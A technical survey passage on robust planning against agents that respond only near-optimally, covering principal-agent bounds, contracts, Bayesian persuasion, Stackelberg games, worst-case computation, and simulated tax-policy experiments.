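Lin and Chen (2024) prove in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* that this pattern is general. The planner's loss is at most proportional to ε if the agent does not randomize, and to √ε if it may. In Stackelberg games with payoffs between −1 and 1, the loss is at most 2ε/Δ in the first case and 4√(ε/Δ) in the second, for ε below Δ. The square root arises because an agent with an expected shortfall of ε can, with probability √ε, take an action that is √ε worse than its best one. The planner may lose its entire payoff whenever that happens.

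If the only errors are in the learned reward, the planner needs to check only single replies in a one-shot decision. At a reward error of 0.005, which corresponds to ε = 0.01, using the randomized set instead lowers the guarantee from 0.697 to 0.611 without protecting against any additional agent that the error could produce.

The larger set covers some realistic mistakes. Lin and Chen show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent following quantal response with precision λ over n actions is in this set when ε = (1 + ln(nλ))/λ. For λ = 100 in the matching game, ε is 0.063 and the guarantee is about 0.49. A planner that knew the agent followed quantal response with this λ could expect about 0.68. The difference of about 0.19 comes from not knowing how the agent makes mistakes.

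### Contracts

An employer who pays by results has another way to make the worker prefer the right action. Bacchiocchi and colleagues find that, in this setting, the employer's loss from guarding against the whole set does not depend on the inducibility gap.

Their method is to give the worker a share s of the employer's revenue and reduce the original payments by the same fraction. Consider an effort level that would have cost the employer an amount D under the original contract, compared with the effort it wanted. Under the new contract the worker loses at least sD by choosing it. A worker who accepts a shortfall of at most ε can therefore cause damage of at most ε/s. The employer keeps a fraction 1 − s of its original profit, so it earns at least

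(1 − s) · (U\* − ε/s).

With s = √ε, the employer secures at least U\* − 2√ε + ε when revenues and effort costs lie between 0 and 1. If U\* is 0.7 and ε is 0.01, the worker receives a tenth of revenue and the employer secures 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with the general bound of 0.51. Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct contracts that come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no better formula of this kind exists.

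The guarantee also has an upper limit, because the worker can always do nothing, at no cost to itself and no benefit to the employer. Unless the contract leaves the worker at least ε better off than doing nothing would, the set includes doing nothing, and the guarantee is zero or less. The employer can therefore secure at most the total surplus minus ε, or nothing if ε is larger than the surplus. The guarantee changes continuously with ε between 0 and 1, whereas it jumps in the matching game and the staircase.

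### Persuasion

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) uses a standard persuasion example with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict. The prosecutor commits in advance to a rule for reporting evidence, and the judge knows the rule.

The ordinary optimum is to report "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. A defendant reported guilty is then guilty with probability 0.5, so the judge is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. The conviction rate is 60 percent. If the judge's decision may fall even slightly short of the best one, the judge can acquit everyone, which reduces the conviction rate to zero.

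The prosecutor can fix this by falsely reporting fewer innocent defendants as guilty. For the expected payoff from conviction to exceed that from acquittal by ε, a defendant reported as guilty must be guilty with probability (1 + ε)/2, which gives a conviction rate of 0.6/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.1, the prosecutor reports about 35 percent of innocent defendants as guilty instead of 43 percent, and the conviction rate is 54.5 percent.

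Chen and Lin turn this repair into a general method. With a small probability α, the sender replaces its usual signal with a recommendation of whatever is truly best for the receiver. This costs the sender at most α and gives the receiver a strict reason to follow each recommendation. The sender's loss is then at most

ε/(μ_min · Δ),

where μ_min is the probability of the rarest state of the world and Δ is now the smallest lead of the best action over the second-best in any state. The bound assumes that every action is the unique best one in some state. For the prosecutor at ε = 0.1 it allows a loss of 0.33, six times the actual loss of 0.055. If the receiver stays within the tolerance only with probability 1 − η, the loss can rise by a further η.

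The assumption about actions matters. In another of their examples, the action the sender wants is sometimes as good for the receiver as the alternative but never better. The sender earns 0.5 if the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favor. Otherwise the receiver can always take the alternative, whatever the sender reveals, so the sender's guarantee is 0.

Here too, the planner gives up more when the judge can randomize. Lin and Chen calculate that at ε = 0.01 a judge who may randomize can hold the conviction rate to about 45.5 percent, while one who makes a definite choice after each report can hold it to 59.4 percent. The best robust rule is also harder to find than the ordinary one. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, note that the sender can no longer limit its search to signals that simply recommend an action.

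### Agents that learn

Lin and Chen study an agent that doesn't know the plan at first and learns from experience how to respond over T rounds. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned in total by following the best fixed rule in hindsight. With a *no-regret* algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

If the planner repeats the same plan every round, the agent's average behavior is a randomized reply whose shortfall is at most the average regret. The planner can therefore set ε equal to Reg(T)/T and use the robust plan. It earns at least

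U\* − O(√(Reg(T)/T))

per round, and needs to know only the regret bound, not the algorithm. Common algorithms have regret of order √T. The tolerance then shrinks like 1/√T, and the bound on the planner's loss shrinks only like T to the power −1/4. Reducing it by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Lin and Chen also give an example where the square-root rate is unavoidable, even for a planner who adapts its plan as the game goes on.

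Some learning agents let the planner earn more than the ordinary optimum. Lin and Chen's example is a persuasion game with two equally likely states, A and B. The receiver chooses, for each signal, whichever action has paid best after that signal in the past. In the first half of the game, signal 1 means A and signal 2 means B. The sender then swaps the meanings, and the receiver's accumulated experience misleads it:

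| Receiver's action | Receiver's payoff in A | Receiver's payoff in B | Sender's payoff in A | Sender's payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | slightly above 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **M** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

After the swap, signal 1 means B, where M would be best. But M has a bad record after signal 1, and L soon loses its small advantage, so the receiver settles on R and the sender earns 2. Over the whole game the sender averages about 0.5 per round, although the ordinary optimum is 0. (Lin and Chen's printed table gives the sender −2 for M in state A, but their calculation needs the 0 shown here.)

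A stronger kind of learning prevents this. A *no-swap-regret* agent would have gained little by replacing one action with another every time it took the first action after a given signal. Against such an agent, no planner can average more than U\* + O(SReg(T)/T), where SReg(T) is the agent's swap regret. Lin and Chen prove this for agents without private information, even if the planner knows the learning algorithm.

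### Several followers

When several agents respond to one another, the planner can face more than one equilibrium even at ε = 0. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an example in which the leader loses whatever its two followers earn between them. The leader's first option has one equilibrium that pays the followers 2 each and another that pays them 3 each. The second option has equilibria that pay them 1 each and 100 each. A leader who expects the equilibrium that is better for it takes the second option and hopes for −2. But the followers have a strong reason to settle on the equilibrium that pays them 100 each, which leaves the leader with −200. The robust leader takes the first option and gets at least −6.

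With unbounded actions, even a vanishing tolerance can be costly. In a second example from the same paper, each of two followers picks a number from zero upward, a₁ and a₂, and both receive

J = a₁a₂ / [(1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)].

The leader picks a number a and earns 4a − a² − 2aJ. The only exact equilibrium is for both followers to pick zero, because against any positive number a larger one is slightly better, so no best reply exists. The leader then chooses a = 2 and earns 4. But if both followers pick very large numbers, each follower's payoff is already so close to its maximum of 1 that changing would gain almost nothing. For every positive ε, pairs of large enough numbers are therefore approximate equilibria, and under them a leader who chose a = 2 earns almost nothing. As ε shrinks to zero, the best payoff the leader can guarantee tends to at most 1.

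For this reason, the paper defines the robust leader's value as the limit of its guarantees against approximate equilibria, rather than its guarantee against exact ones. This example could not occur in a game with finitely many actions, because the approximate equilibria under any fixed plan would approach exact ones as ε shrinks.

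## How is the worst-case plan computed?

A planner has to solve two nested problems to find the plan with the best worst-case value. The inner problem is to find, for a given plan, the policy in the near-optimal set that is worst for the planner. The outer problem is to compare plans by their worst-case values. When a single agent acts in a finite decision process, the inner problem is easy, and most of the difficulty is in the outer one.

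### The worst policy for a fixed plan

Let V\* be the best learned return under the plan. Suppose the planner's payoff is also a discounted sum over steps, such as the tax it collects each year, and write u(s, a) for the payoff in one step. If the planner and the agent discount at the same rate, return and payoff are both linear in the occupancy measure d. The worst policy then solves a linear program:

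minimize Σ u(s, a) · d(s, a), subject to

- Σ_a d(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ r̂(s, a) · d(s, a) ≥ V\* − ε
- d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The first constraint makes the visits to each state equal the probability p₀ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, so that d corresponds to an actual policy. The second keeps that policy in the near-optimal set. The policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d over all actions in s. With 100 states and 4 actions, the program has 400 variables and 101 constraints besides the sign conditions, which is small for a standard solver.

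In *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019) build their adversary in the same way. They take the follower's linear program, replace its objective and add one constraint. The method covers only payoffs that are sums over steps. It does not cover the social welfare measure used by Zhao and colleagues, for example, because that measure is equality times productivity, which is not linear in d.

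Return to the household with a best return of 100 and a tolerance of 3, and add the tax revenue from each choice:

| | Household's return | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **Overtime** | 100 | 30 |
| **No overtime** | 98 | 28 |
| **Deferred income** | 97.5 | 24 |
| **Quitting** | 80 | 0 |

The worst single choice within the tolerance is deferring income, which leaves revenue of 24. The linear program finds a slightly worse plan, in which the household defers income with probability 0.971 and quits with probability 0.029. This brings its return to exactly 97 and revenue to 23.3.

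The worst case never requires mixing more than two deterministic policies. The occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners are the deterministic policies. The near-optimality constraint cuts this polytope, and each new corner lies on an edge between two old ones. A linear program always has a solution at a corner, so the worst policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies. The mixture can also be written as one policy that randomizes in a single state, because a corner solution has at most one more positive entry than there are visited states. Every visited state needs at least one positive entry, so only one state can have two.

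Ruling out randomization makes the inner problem harder. Suppose an agent makes three separate choices, with a total tolerance of 3. The harmful option in the first choice lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and the planner's by 10. The harmful options in the second and third choices each lower the agent's payoff by 1.5, and they lower the planner's by 7 and 6.9 respectively. The linear program's solution includes harmful options in order of damage to the planner per unit of the agent's shortfall, so it has the first for certain and the second with probability two thirds, for an expected damage of about 14.7. An agent that cannot randomize does the most damage by taking the second and third options, for a total of 13.9. Choosing whole items under a budget is the knapsack problem, which is *NP-hard*, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time polynomial in the size of the input unless P =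 NP.

The program limits the agent's shortfall only from the start, so it gives the worst case over the large set. The planner can bracket the worst case over the small set (policies that are optimal for some reward within δ of r̂) with two easy computations. The linear program with ε = 2δ/(1−γ) gives a lower limit. The planner gets an upper limit by deleting every action that loses more than 2δ when the agent behaves optimally afterward, then finding the worst policy that uses only the remaining actions. Any such policy passes the 2δ test for the small set.

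### Putting a price on the shortfall

The planner can also replace the near-optimality constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 on each unit of lost return. (This λ is unrelated to the precision in quantal response.) For a given price, the adversary maximizes

λ · Ĵ(π) − U(π),

which is an ordinary decision problem with reward λr̂(s, a) − u(s, a) at each step. At λ = 0 the adversary only harms the planner, and at a very high λ it behaves like an agent that maximizes r̂. This is the *Lagrangian* form of the problem. By linear programming duality, the worst-case value equals

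max over λ ≥ 0 of { λ(V\* − ε) − max over π of [λĴ(π) − U(π)] }.

Every λ gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case value, so the planner can stop searching early and still have a guarantee. In the tax example, λ = 2 makes deferred income the adversary's best choice, with a value of 2 × 97.5 − 24 = 171, and the bound is 2 × 97 − 171 = 23. The bound is tightest at λ = 24/17.5, or about 1.37, where it equals the exact worst-case value of about 23.3. This λ is also the revenue the plan loses for each further unit of tolerance.

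At the best penalty on shortfall, deferring income and quitting are equally good for the adversary. The adversary defers income and falls short by 2.5 if the penalty is slightly higher, and quits and falls short by 20 if it is slightly lower. A solver that returns one deterministic policy therefore never produces a shortfall of 3 at any fixed penalty, and has to average the two policies to reach it.

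### Choosing the plan in a one-shot game

In the ordinary Stackelberg problem, the leader solves a linear program for each of the follower's n replies to find the best plan that makes that reply optimal. With a tolerance, the leader also has to know which other replies are near-optimal, because any of them could determine the worst case.

Gan and colleagues solve this problem exactly by dividing the possible plans into regions. All plans in a region have the same set of near-optimal responses, the same best response for the follower and the same worst response for the leader. Within a region, the leader's worst-case payoff is linear in the plan, so one linear program finds the best plan there. The matching game with ε = 0.2 has four regions. Only response 1 is near-optimal when the leader plays its second action with probability at most 0.4, and only response 2 is near-optimal when that probability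 is at least 0.6. Between these values both responses are near-optimal, and this range splits into two regions at 0.5, where the follower's best response changes. The leader's highest worst-case payoff is 0.64 in the first region and 0 in the other three.

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of replies, because each reply may be in the set or outside it. For n replies, there are up to n(n+1) · 2ⁿ⁻² combinations, which is 28,160 for 10 replies and about 250 billion for 30.

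Gan and colleagues show that this difficulty is not specific to their method, because even finding a plan within 1/(2n) of the best guarantee is NP-hard. Their proof uses the exact cover problem. Given a list of triples drawn from 3k elements, the task is to decide whether some k of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each triple becomes an action of the leader, so a plan assigns probabilities to triples. The follower has three kinds of reply:

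- A safe reply is always optimal and pays the leader 1/k.
- Each element has a reply that pays the leader nothing. It is near-optimal unless the triples containing that element have a total probability of about 1/k or more.
- Each triple has a reply that becomes near-optimal once the triple has more than a negligible probability. It pays the leader exactly that probability.

To earn 1/k, the leader must cover every element and give each triple it uses a probability of at least 1/k. Since probabilities add up to 1, the leader can use at most k triples, and these form an exact cover.

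For example, suppose there are six elements, so k = 2. If the list contains {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, the leader plays each with probability 0.5 and gets 0.5. If the list is {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {1,5,6} and {2,4,6}, no two triples cover all six elements. The leader can still cover each element with probability 0.5 by playing all four triples equally often, but the triple replies then give it only 0.25, and no plan does noticeably better. An algorithm that could reliably distinguish 1/k from 1/(2k) would therefore solve exact cover.

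The theorem rules out methods whose running time is polynomial in both the size of the game and the inverse of the error, unless P = NP. It does not rule out a fast method for a fixed error such as 0.05, and Gan and colleagues left that question open in 2023. They do give a *quasi-polynomial* scheme, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. For m leader actions and an error of e, its running time is of order

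m^⌈ln(2n)/(2e²)⌉ · n log n.

The scheme relies on a sampling result. For any randomized plan, there is a plan whose probabilities are multiples of 1/K, with K = ⌈ln(2n)/(2e²)⌉, that changes the leader's payoff from every reply by at most e. But the follower's near-optimal set may differ between the two plans, so testing only the plans on this grid is not enough. The algorithm instead searches all plans with leader payoffs similar to those of each grid plan. It sets a target payoff, lists the replies that would give the leader less, and uses linear programs to look for a plan that keeps those replies out of the follower's near-optimal set.

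The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest. With 10 actions on each side and an error of 0.1, K is 150 and the grid has about 140 trillion plans, whereas the exact method requires solving at most 28,160 linear programs.

When the inducibility gap Δ exceeds ε, the planner can find the mixed plan behind the (1 − ε/Δ) · U\* bound by solving only about n linear programs. This plan's guarantee is within ε/Δ of the best possible. The hard games are therefore those in which the planner cannot give every reply a lead larger than ε.

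If the leader must estimate all payoffs from noisy trials, with errors of up to e, Gan and colleagues solve the estimated game with tolerance ε + 2e. The resulting plan guarantees at least the robust value for tolerance ε + 4e, minus 2e. In the matching game with ε = 0.2 and e = 0.01, this guarantee is 0.608, compared with 0.64 with exact payoffs. For 10 actions on each side and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 41,000 trials of each pair of actions.

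### Randomized replies are easier to compute

All these hardness results concern followers who choose a single reply. If the follower may randomize, the Lagrangian form gives a much faster method. Fix λ and guess which reply j̃ is the follower's best. With u(x, j) and v(x, j) for the leader's and follower's payoffs, the leader chooses a plan x and a guarantee g to maximize g subject to

g ≤ u(x, j) + λ · [v(x, j̃) − v(x, j) − ε] for every reply j.

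This is a linear program, and trying every j̃ means solving n of them for each λ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best λ is at most 1/ε, and changing λ by 0.01 changes the guarantee by at most 0.01. A grid of λ values spaced 0.02 apart therefore comes within 0.01 of the best guarantee. At ε = 0.05, the grid has about 1,000 values, which requires about 10,000 linear programs for 10 replies and 30,000 for 30.

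In the matching game with ε = 0.2, λ = 0.72 gives a plan that uses the second action with probability 0.157 and guarantees 0.350, which matches the direct calculation. Randomized replies thus lower the planner's guarantee but make it easier to compute.

The method does not extend to long decision processes because the planner would have to guess the agent's best policy from too many candidates. With 100 states and 4 actions per state, there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies.

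### Persuasion

Under a tolerance, the sender may need more signals than one recommendation for each action. In an example from Yang and Zhang, the sender and the receiver both earn 1 if the receiver's action matches the state, which is nearly always 0 or 1. In a very rare third state, neither earns anything. With a tolerance of 1, the receiver may take the wrong action unless it knows the state for certain. If the sender has only two signals, one for each action, the rare state must share at least one of them with another state. In the worst case, the sender earns nothing from that signal and at most about 0.5 overall. With a third signal reserved for the rare state, it earns almost 1.

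A signal therefore has to determine both the receiver's best action and its whole near-optimal set. With n actions, there are up to n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such signals (5,120 for 10 actions), and a linear program of corresponding size finds the best rule. When there are few states, most of these signals cannot occur, because the receiver's possible beliefs form a low-dimensional space in which only a limited number of near-optimal sets arise. Yang and Zhang find these sets by moving from one to the next, changing one action at a time. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of states.

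Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard when there are many states and many actions. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some half of a list of integers adds up to zero, given that the whole list does. Each integer corresponds to a state. The receiver's options let the sender reach the target payoff only if each signal leaves exactly half of the states possible, all equally likely, with integers that add up to zero. As in Stackelberg games, a quasi-polynomial scheme finds approximate solutions. Yang and Zhang's theorem is about the exact optimum, although Bacchiocchi and colleagues describe the hardness result as covering approximation too.

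### What makes contracts easier

For contracts, Bacchiocchi and colleagues find the exact robust optimum in polynomial time. Their algorithm guesses which action is best for the worker and which near-optimal action is worst for the employer. Every other action must then fall outside the near-optimal set, be no worse for the employer than the guessed worst action, or both. With n actions, these either-or conditions could produce 2ⁿ cases, as in a Stackelberg game.

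But a payment only moves money from the employer to the worker, so under any contract the sum of their payoffs from an action is its revenue minus the cost of effort. This sum, the action's surplus, determines which of the two conditions is easier to meet.

Suppose the employer's guarantee is 0.4, the worker's best payoff is 0.15 and ε is 0.05. Each action must then either pay the worker at most 0.10, which puts it outside the set, or give the employer at least 0.4. If an action has a surplus of 0.3, giving the employer 0.4 or more would leave the worker with at most −0.1, so the action would be outside the set anyway. The algorithm therefore needs to require only that the worker gets at most 0.10. If the surplus is 0.7, paying the worker at most 0.10 would leave the employer with at least 0.6, so the algorithm needs to require only that the employer gets at least 0.4.

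The dividing line is the employer's guarantee plus the worker's best payoff minus ε, here 0.5. The contract determines where this line falls, but with the actions sorted by surplus, it has only n + 1 possible positions. Each position, combined with one of the n² guesses for the two actions, gives one linear program. The total is n²(n+1) programs, which is 1,100 for 10 actions and 27,900 for 30. In a general Stackelberg game, a plan can change the two players' payoffs from a reply independently, so no such ordering exists.

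(A lemma in the paper assigns the two conditions the wrong way round. As printed, it would require the worker's option of doing nothing to bring the employer at least its guarantee, which is impossible if the guarantee is positive. The derivation just before the lemma supports the assignment given here.)

### COBRA's integer program

Pita and colleagues leave the search through possible near-optimal sets to a general-purpose solver. Their program for COBRA extends the one that scheduled security staff at Los Angeles airport. Let b be the attacker's best payoff, g the defender's guarantee and M a very large number. For each reply j, the variable q_j is 1 if the program treats j as the attacker's best reply, and h_j is 1 if it treats j as near-optimal. Both are 0 otherwise, and exactly one q_j is 1. The defender maximizes g subject to

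- 0 ≤ b − v(x, j) ≤ M(1 − q_j)
- ε(1 − h_j) ≤ b − v(x, j) ≤ ε + M(1 − h_j)
- g ≤ u(x, j) + M(1 − h_j)

The large number M switches constraints on and off. When q_j is 1, the first line forces reply j to earn the attacker's best payoff. When h_j is 1, the second line limits the shortfall of j to at most ε, and the third keeps the guarantee g at or below the defender's payoff from j. When h_j is 0, the shortfall must be at least ε, and the limit on g disappears. If the shortfall is exactly ε, h_j can be 0 or 1, and the solver picks the more favorable value. Gan and colleagues criticized this inconsistency at the boundary.

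To model an attacker who misperceives the patrols, Pita and colleagues use the perceived probabilities in v and keep the true ones in u. With several types of attacker, each type gets its own variables, and the defender maximizes the average guarantee, weighted by how likely each type is.

A solver fixes some of the 0–1 variables and temporarily lets the others take fractional values. If the best solution to this relaxed problem is no better than the best plan found so far, the solver discards all plans with those fixed values. The running time is still exponential in the worst case. Even the ordinary optimum is NP-hard to find when there are many attacker types.

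### Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization

Besançon and colleagues study planners whose constraints must hold for every near-optimal reply by a follower. In one example, the planner wants the smallest x ≥ 0 for which the follower's choice y is at least 1 − x/10. The follower wants y as large as possible, up to 1 + x/10. If the follower optimizes exactly, x = 0 is enough. With a tolerance of 0.1, the follower could choose 0.9 at x = 0, which is below the required 1. The planner has to raise x to 0.5, where the follower's choice is at least 1.05 − 0.1 = 0.95, the required minimum.

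With more variables, checking all near-optimal replies is itself an optimization problem. If that problem is linear, duality provides a short certificate, a list of numbers that proves that no near-optimal reply violates the constraint. The planner can then search for a plan and its certificates together, in a single problem with no inner search. For the decision process above, a certificate consists of one number w(s) per state and a price λ ≥ 0 such that

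w(s) ≤ u(s, a) − λr̂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) for every state and action.

It guarantees the planner a payoff of at least Σ p₀(s) · w(s) + λ(V\* − ε).

A difficulty remains when the plan changes the rewards, because the problem then contains the product of λ and r̂, which is not linear. Besançon and colleagues remove such products when the follower's problem is linear and the plan affects only its constraints. The set of possible certificates then doesn't depend on the plan, and the planner only needs to check the finitely many corners of the polyhedron they form. The planner can use 0–1 variables, as in COBRA, to require that at least one corner proves the constraint. The number of corners can be exponential.

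*Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems* shows that protecting a plan against near-optimal replies usually doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class. To check a proposed plan, one solves the follower's problem and then solves a modified version of it for each of the planner's constraints. Each modified version has a different objective and one extra linear constraint. If the modified versions are no harder than the follower's original problem, checking the plan is no harder either.

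When the follower solves a linear program and the planner's constraints are also linear, the robust problem stays in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. When the follower's own problem is in NP and remains there after these changes, the robust problem stays in Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP, as the ordinary problem is. The condition on the changed problem matters because an added constraint can make a problem harder. For example, the agent with three separate choices can find its best deterministic policy trivially, but one extra constraint turned its problem into a knapsack problem.

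### Finding the worst equilibrium

With several agents, the inner problem is hard even for a fixed plan. The coarse correlated equilibria of a game are again the solutions of linear inequalities, one for each agent and each fixed action it could switch to. But the linear program has one variable for every combination of the agents' actions. Three taxpayers with 7 actions each have 343 combinations, and twenty have about 8 × 10¹⁶.

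Finding some equilibrium of this kind is easy, because the average play of no-regret learners converges to one. The planner needs the worst one, and Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) that finding it is NP-hard. Barman and Ligett (2015) strengthened the result by showing that, for some payoffs, it is NP-hard to find any equilibrium that is worse for the planner than the best one. A simulation that always ends in a good equilibrium may therefore provide no evidence about the bad ones.

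Zhao and colleagues obtain an approximation for *smooth games*. Let c_i be the cost to agent i and C the total cost. A game is (α, β)-smooth if, for any two joint behaviors x and x\*,

Σ c_i(x\*_i, x₋ᵢ) ≤ α · C(x\*) + β · C(x).

The left side adds up each agent's cost when it switches to its part of x\* while the others stay at x. If x is an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so C(x) is at most this sum. If β is below 1, then C(x) ≤ ρ · C(x\*), where ρ = α/(1−β). Even the worst equilibrium therefore costs at most ρ times as much as the best joint behavior.

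In a linear congestion game, drivers choose routes, and the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers. Such games are smooth with α = 5/3 and β = 1/3, which gives ρ = 2.5.

Zhao and colleagues measure harm to the planner on a positive scale and give an algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium with at least 1/ρ of the greatest harm in any equilibrium, minus a small error. The algorithm starts with a guess at the amount of harm and searches for joint behavior that reaches it while satisfying the equilibrium constraints. During the search, it repeatedly puts more weight on the violated constraints and lets the agents learn against the weighted objective. If the search fails, the algorithm lowers the guess. The running time is polynomial in the number of agents, the number of actions, ρ and the inverse of the error.

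For linear congestion games, 1/ρ is 0.4. Suppose the planner's payoff is at most 100, harm is 100 minus the payoff, and the worst equilibrium gives the planner 40. The algorithm is guaranteed to find an equilibrium with a harm of at least 0.4 × 60 = 24, where the planner's payoff could be as high as 76. A cautious planner can divide the harm found by 0.4 to bound the true worst harm. If the algorithm finds a harm of 24, the true worst harm is at most 60, ignoring the small error.

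Zhao and colleagues state the 0.4 factor for any linear measure of harm, but their theorem also requires smoothness in a modified game where every agent's payoff is the harm. That requirement can fail when agents must coordinate to cause harm. For example, the planner might be harmed only if two agents both choose B. If both currently choose A, neither can cause harm by switching alone, so the left side of the smoothness condition includes none of the harm they could cause together.

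### Self-play with an adjustable price

No-regret algorithms with guarantees are too slow for large simulations, so Zhao and colleagues also give a practical version, their Algorithm 1. It holds the planner's policy fixed and gives each agent i a price λ_i on its own shortfall. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the regret of each agent, which is how much it could gain by changing only its own behavior.
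2. Adjust λ_i according to whether that regret is above or below ε.
3. Train the agents together by self-play, with agent i receiving the reward (λ_i · u_i − u₀)/(1 + λ_i), where u_i is its own payoff and u₀ is the planner's.

The algorithm returns the planner's average payoff over all rounds. The mixed reward is the Lagrangian objective derived above, divided by 1 + λ_i to keep rewards on a similar scale.

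The paper prints the second step as λ_i ← λ_i − η(regret − ε), where η is the learning rate. This has the wrong sign for the mixed reward in the third step. An agent whose regret exceeds ε is sacrificing too much to hurt the planner and should put more weight on its own payoff. The printed rule gives it less, which makes its regret grow further. The rule should be

λ_i ← max{ 0, λ_i + η(regret − ε) }.

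For example, if λ_i is 8, η is 0.01, ε is 5 and the regret is 25, the printed rule lowers λ_i to 7.8 and the corrected one raises it to 8.2. According to the paper's appendix, smaller values of λ make agents more antagonistic. The error appears to come from the paper's formula for the Lagrangian, which subtracts the penalty for excess regret instead of adding it. The pseudocode for training the planner has the same minus sign. In the experiments, however, regret rises with ε as intended, which suggests the software uses the correct sign.

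The penalty weight has to keep changing during training. The adjustable version found some approximate equilibria that none of the fixed values Zhao and colleagues tried reached. The tax example shows one reason. With a fixed weight, the best single policy there falls short by 0, 2.5 or 20, but never by 3.

The algorithm's estimate of the worst case can be wrong in either direction. Each agent trains on its own mixed reward, so the group may miss harm that requires coordination, which makes the estimate too optimistic. If the algorithm underestimates regret, it admits behavior outside the near-optimal set, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. It is likely to underestimate regret in large simulations, where it can't try every possible change in behavior and instead measures how much the agents improve after a little more training.

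To solve the outer problem, Zhao and colleagues train the planner by reinforcement learning alongside the agents, but with a lower learning rate. This makes the method usable for tax schedules in a simulated economy, but does not guarantee that the final plan is the best one. The method also takes more computing power than ordinary training (they list 95 processors rather than 15).

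## What have experiments with simulated agents and people shown?

Zhao and colleagues first checked whether their self-play algorithm finds harmful behavior, using a game in which the planner cannot act. Two agents move a shared marker around a four-by-four grid for 500 steps, one controlling its row and the other its column. The marker's square determines everyone's reward. The game has one Nash equilibrium, which gives the agents little reward and the planner a lot. The agents reached it under ordinary training and under the algorithm at small ε. At larger ε, they moved to squares that gave the planner less reward and themselves more, although an agent could have gained by deviating. The parameter therefore controlled how much reward the agents would give up to harm the planner.

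### Planners that meet unfamiliar agents

In the next experiment, the planner took part alongside three agents, and each of the four controlled one coordinate of a position in a 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 grid of random payoffs. Zhao and colleagues trained each planner against one kind of agent and tested it against five. The adversarial agents subtract either 0.25 or 1 times the planner's reward from their own. The risk-averse agents value each additional unit of reward less than the one before. For every method, the researchers trained 20 planners and kept the 10 that did best in a validation environment. The table gives the planner's average reward and standard error for five of the seven methods.

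| Planner's training | Original agents | Mildly adversarial | Strongly adversarial | Slightly risk-averse | More risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 104 ± 51 | −6 ± 34 | −232 ± 29 | 383 ± 14 | 352 ± 43 |
| Strongly adversarial agents | 131 ± 63 | −23 ± 10 | −47 ± 8 | 286 ± 35 | 290 ± 36 |
| More risk-averse agents | −53 ± 32 | −150 ± 20 | −283 ± 30 | 465 ± 1 | 358 ± 71 |
| Robust, ε = −10 | 227 ± 51 | 49 ± 12 | −137 ± 43 | 265 ± 42 | 292 ± 38 |
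| Robust, ε = 50 | 221 ± 81 | 48 ± 30 | −53 ± 14 | 460 ± 34 | 481 ± 39 |

At ε = 50, the robust planner came within a standard error of the best result against every kind of agent. It scored −53 against the strongest adversaries, compared with −232 for a planner with ordinary training and −47 for one trained on exactly those adversaries.

The adversarial columns favor the robust method, however, because its planner was trained against similar agents, which also maximize their own reward minus 1/λ times the planner's reward, where λ is the adjustable weight on their shortfall. The risk-averse agents are a fairer test because nothing in the training resembles them. With these agents, the robust planner scored 460 against 383 and 481 against 352, and each gap is about twice its standard error.

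The robust planner also scored higher against the original agents, 221 to 104, although guarding against a larger set should lower the planner's score when the agents behave as predicted. This gap is only 1.2 times its standard error, so it may be noise. It may also arise because ordinary training prepares a planner for one equilibrium and the test agents settle on another.

The run with ε = −10 is harder to interpret because regret is never negative, so the set of behaviors within that tolerance is empty. Under the corrected update rule, the weight on each agent's own payoff would keep rising until the agents almost ignored the planner. Zhao and colleagues note that for small ε their method reduces to ordinary sampling of equilibria. Yet the planner trained with ε = −10 did better than the ordinary one against the original and adversarial agents, and worse against slightly risk-averse ones.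 In such runs ε is a training setting, and its value doesn't measure how large a shortfall the planner can withstand.

### Taxes in a simulated economy

The same question arises for the tax experiment, where the main results come from a run with ε = −30. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the planner tries to maximize equality times productivity. The taxpayers in training have a risk aversion of 0.23. Zhao and colleagues then tested the tax plans on taxpayers with other levels of risk aversion, and on noisy taxpayers, whose training rewarded them for acting more randomly. Welfare is comparable only within a column:

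| Tax plan | Original taxpayers | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | Noisy | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 ± 1 | 527 ± 2 | 427 ± 1 | 162 ± 1 | 248 ± 2 | 112 ± 0 |
| US federal rates of 2018 | 335 ± 8 | 637 ± 5 | 497 ± 2 | 150 ± 2 | 270 ± 1 | 121 ± 0 |
| Saez formula, from tax theory | 381 ± 1 | 597 ± 3 | 487 ± 4 | 189 ± 1 | 265 ± 0 | 127 ± 0 |
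| Learned on original taxpayers | 386 ± 2 | 628 ± 5 | 515 ± 1 | 123 ± 13 | 267 ± 0 | 129 ± 1 |
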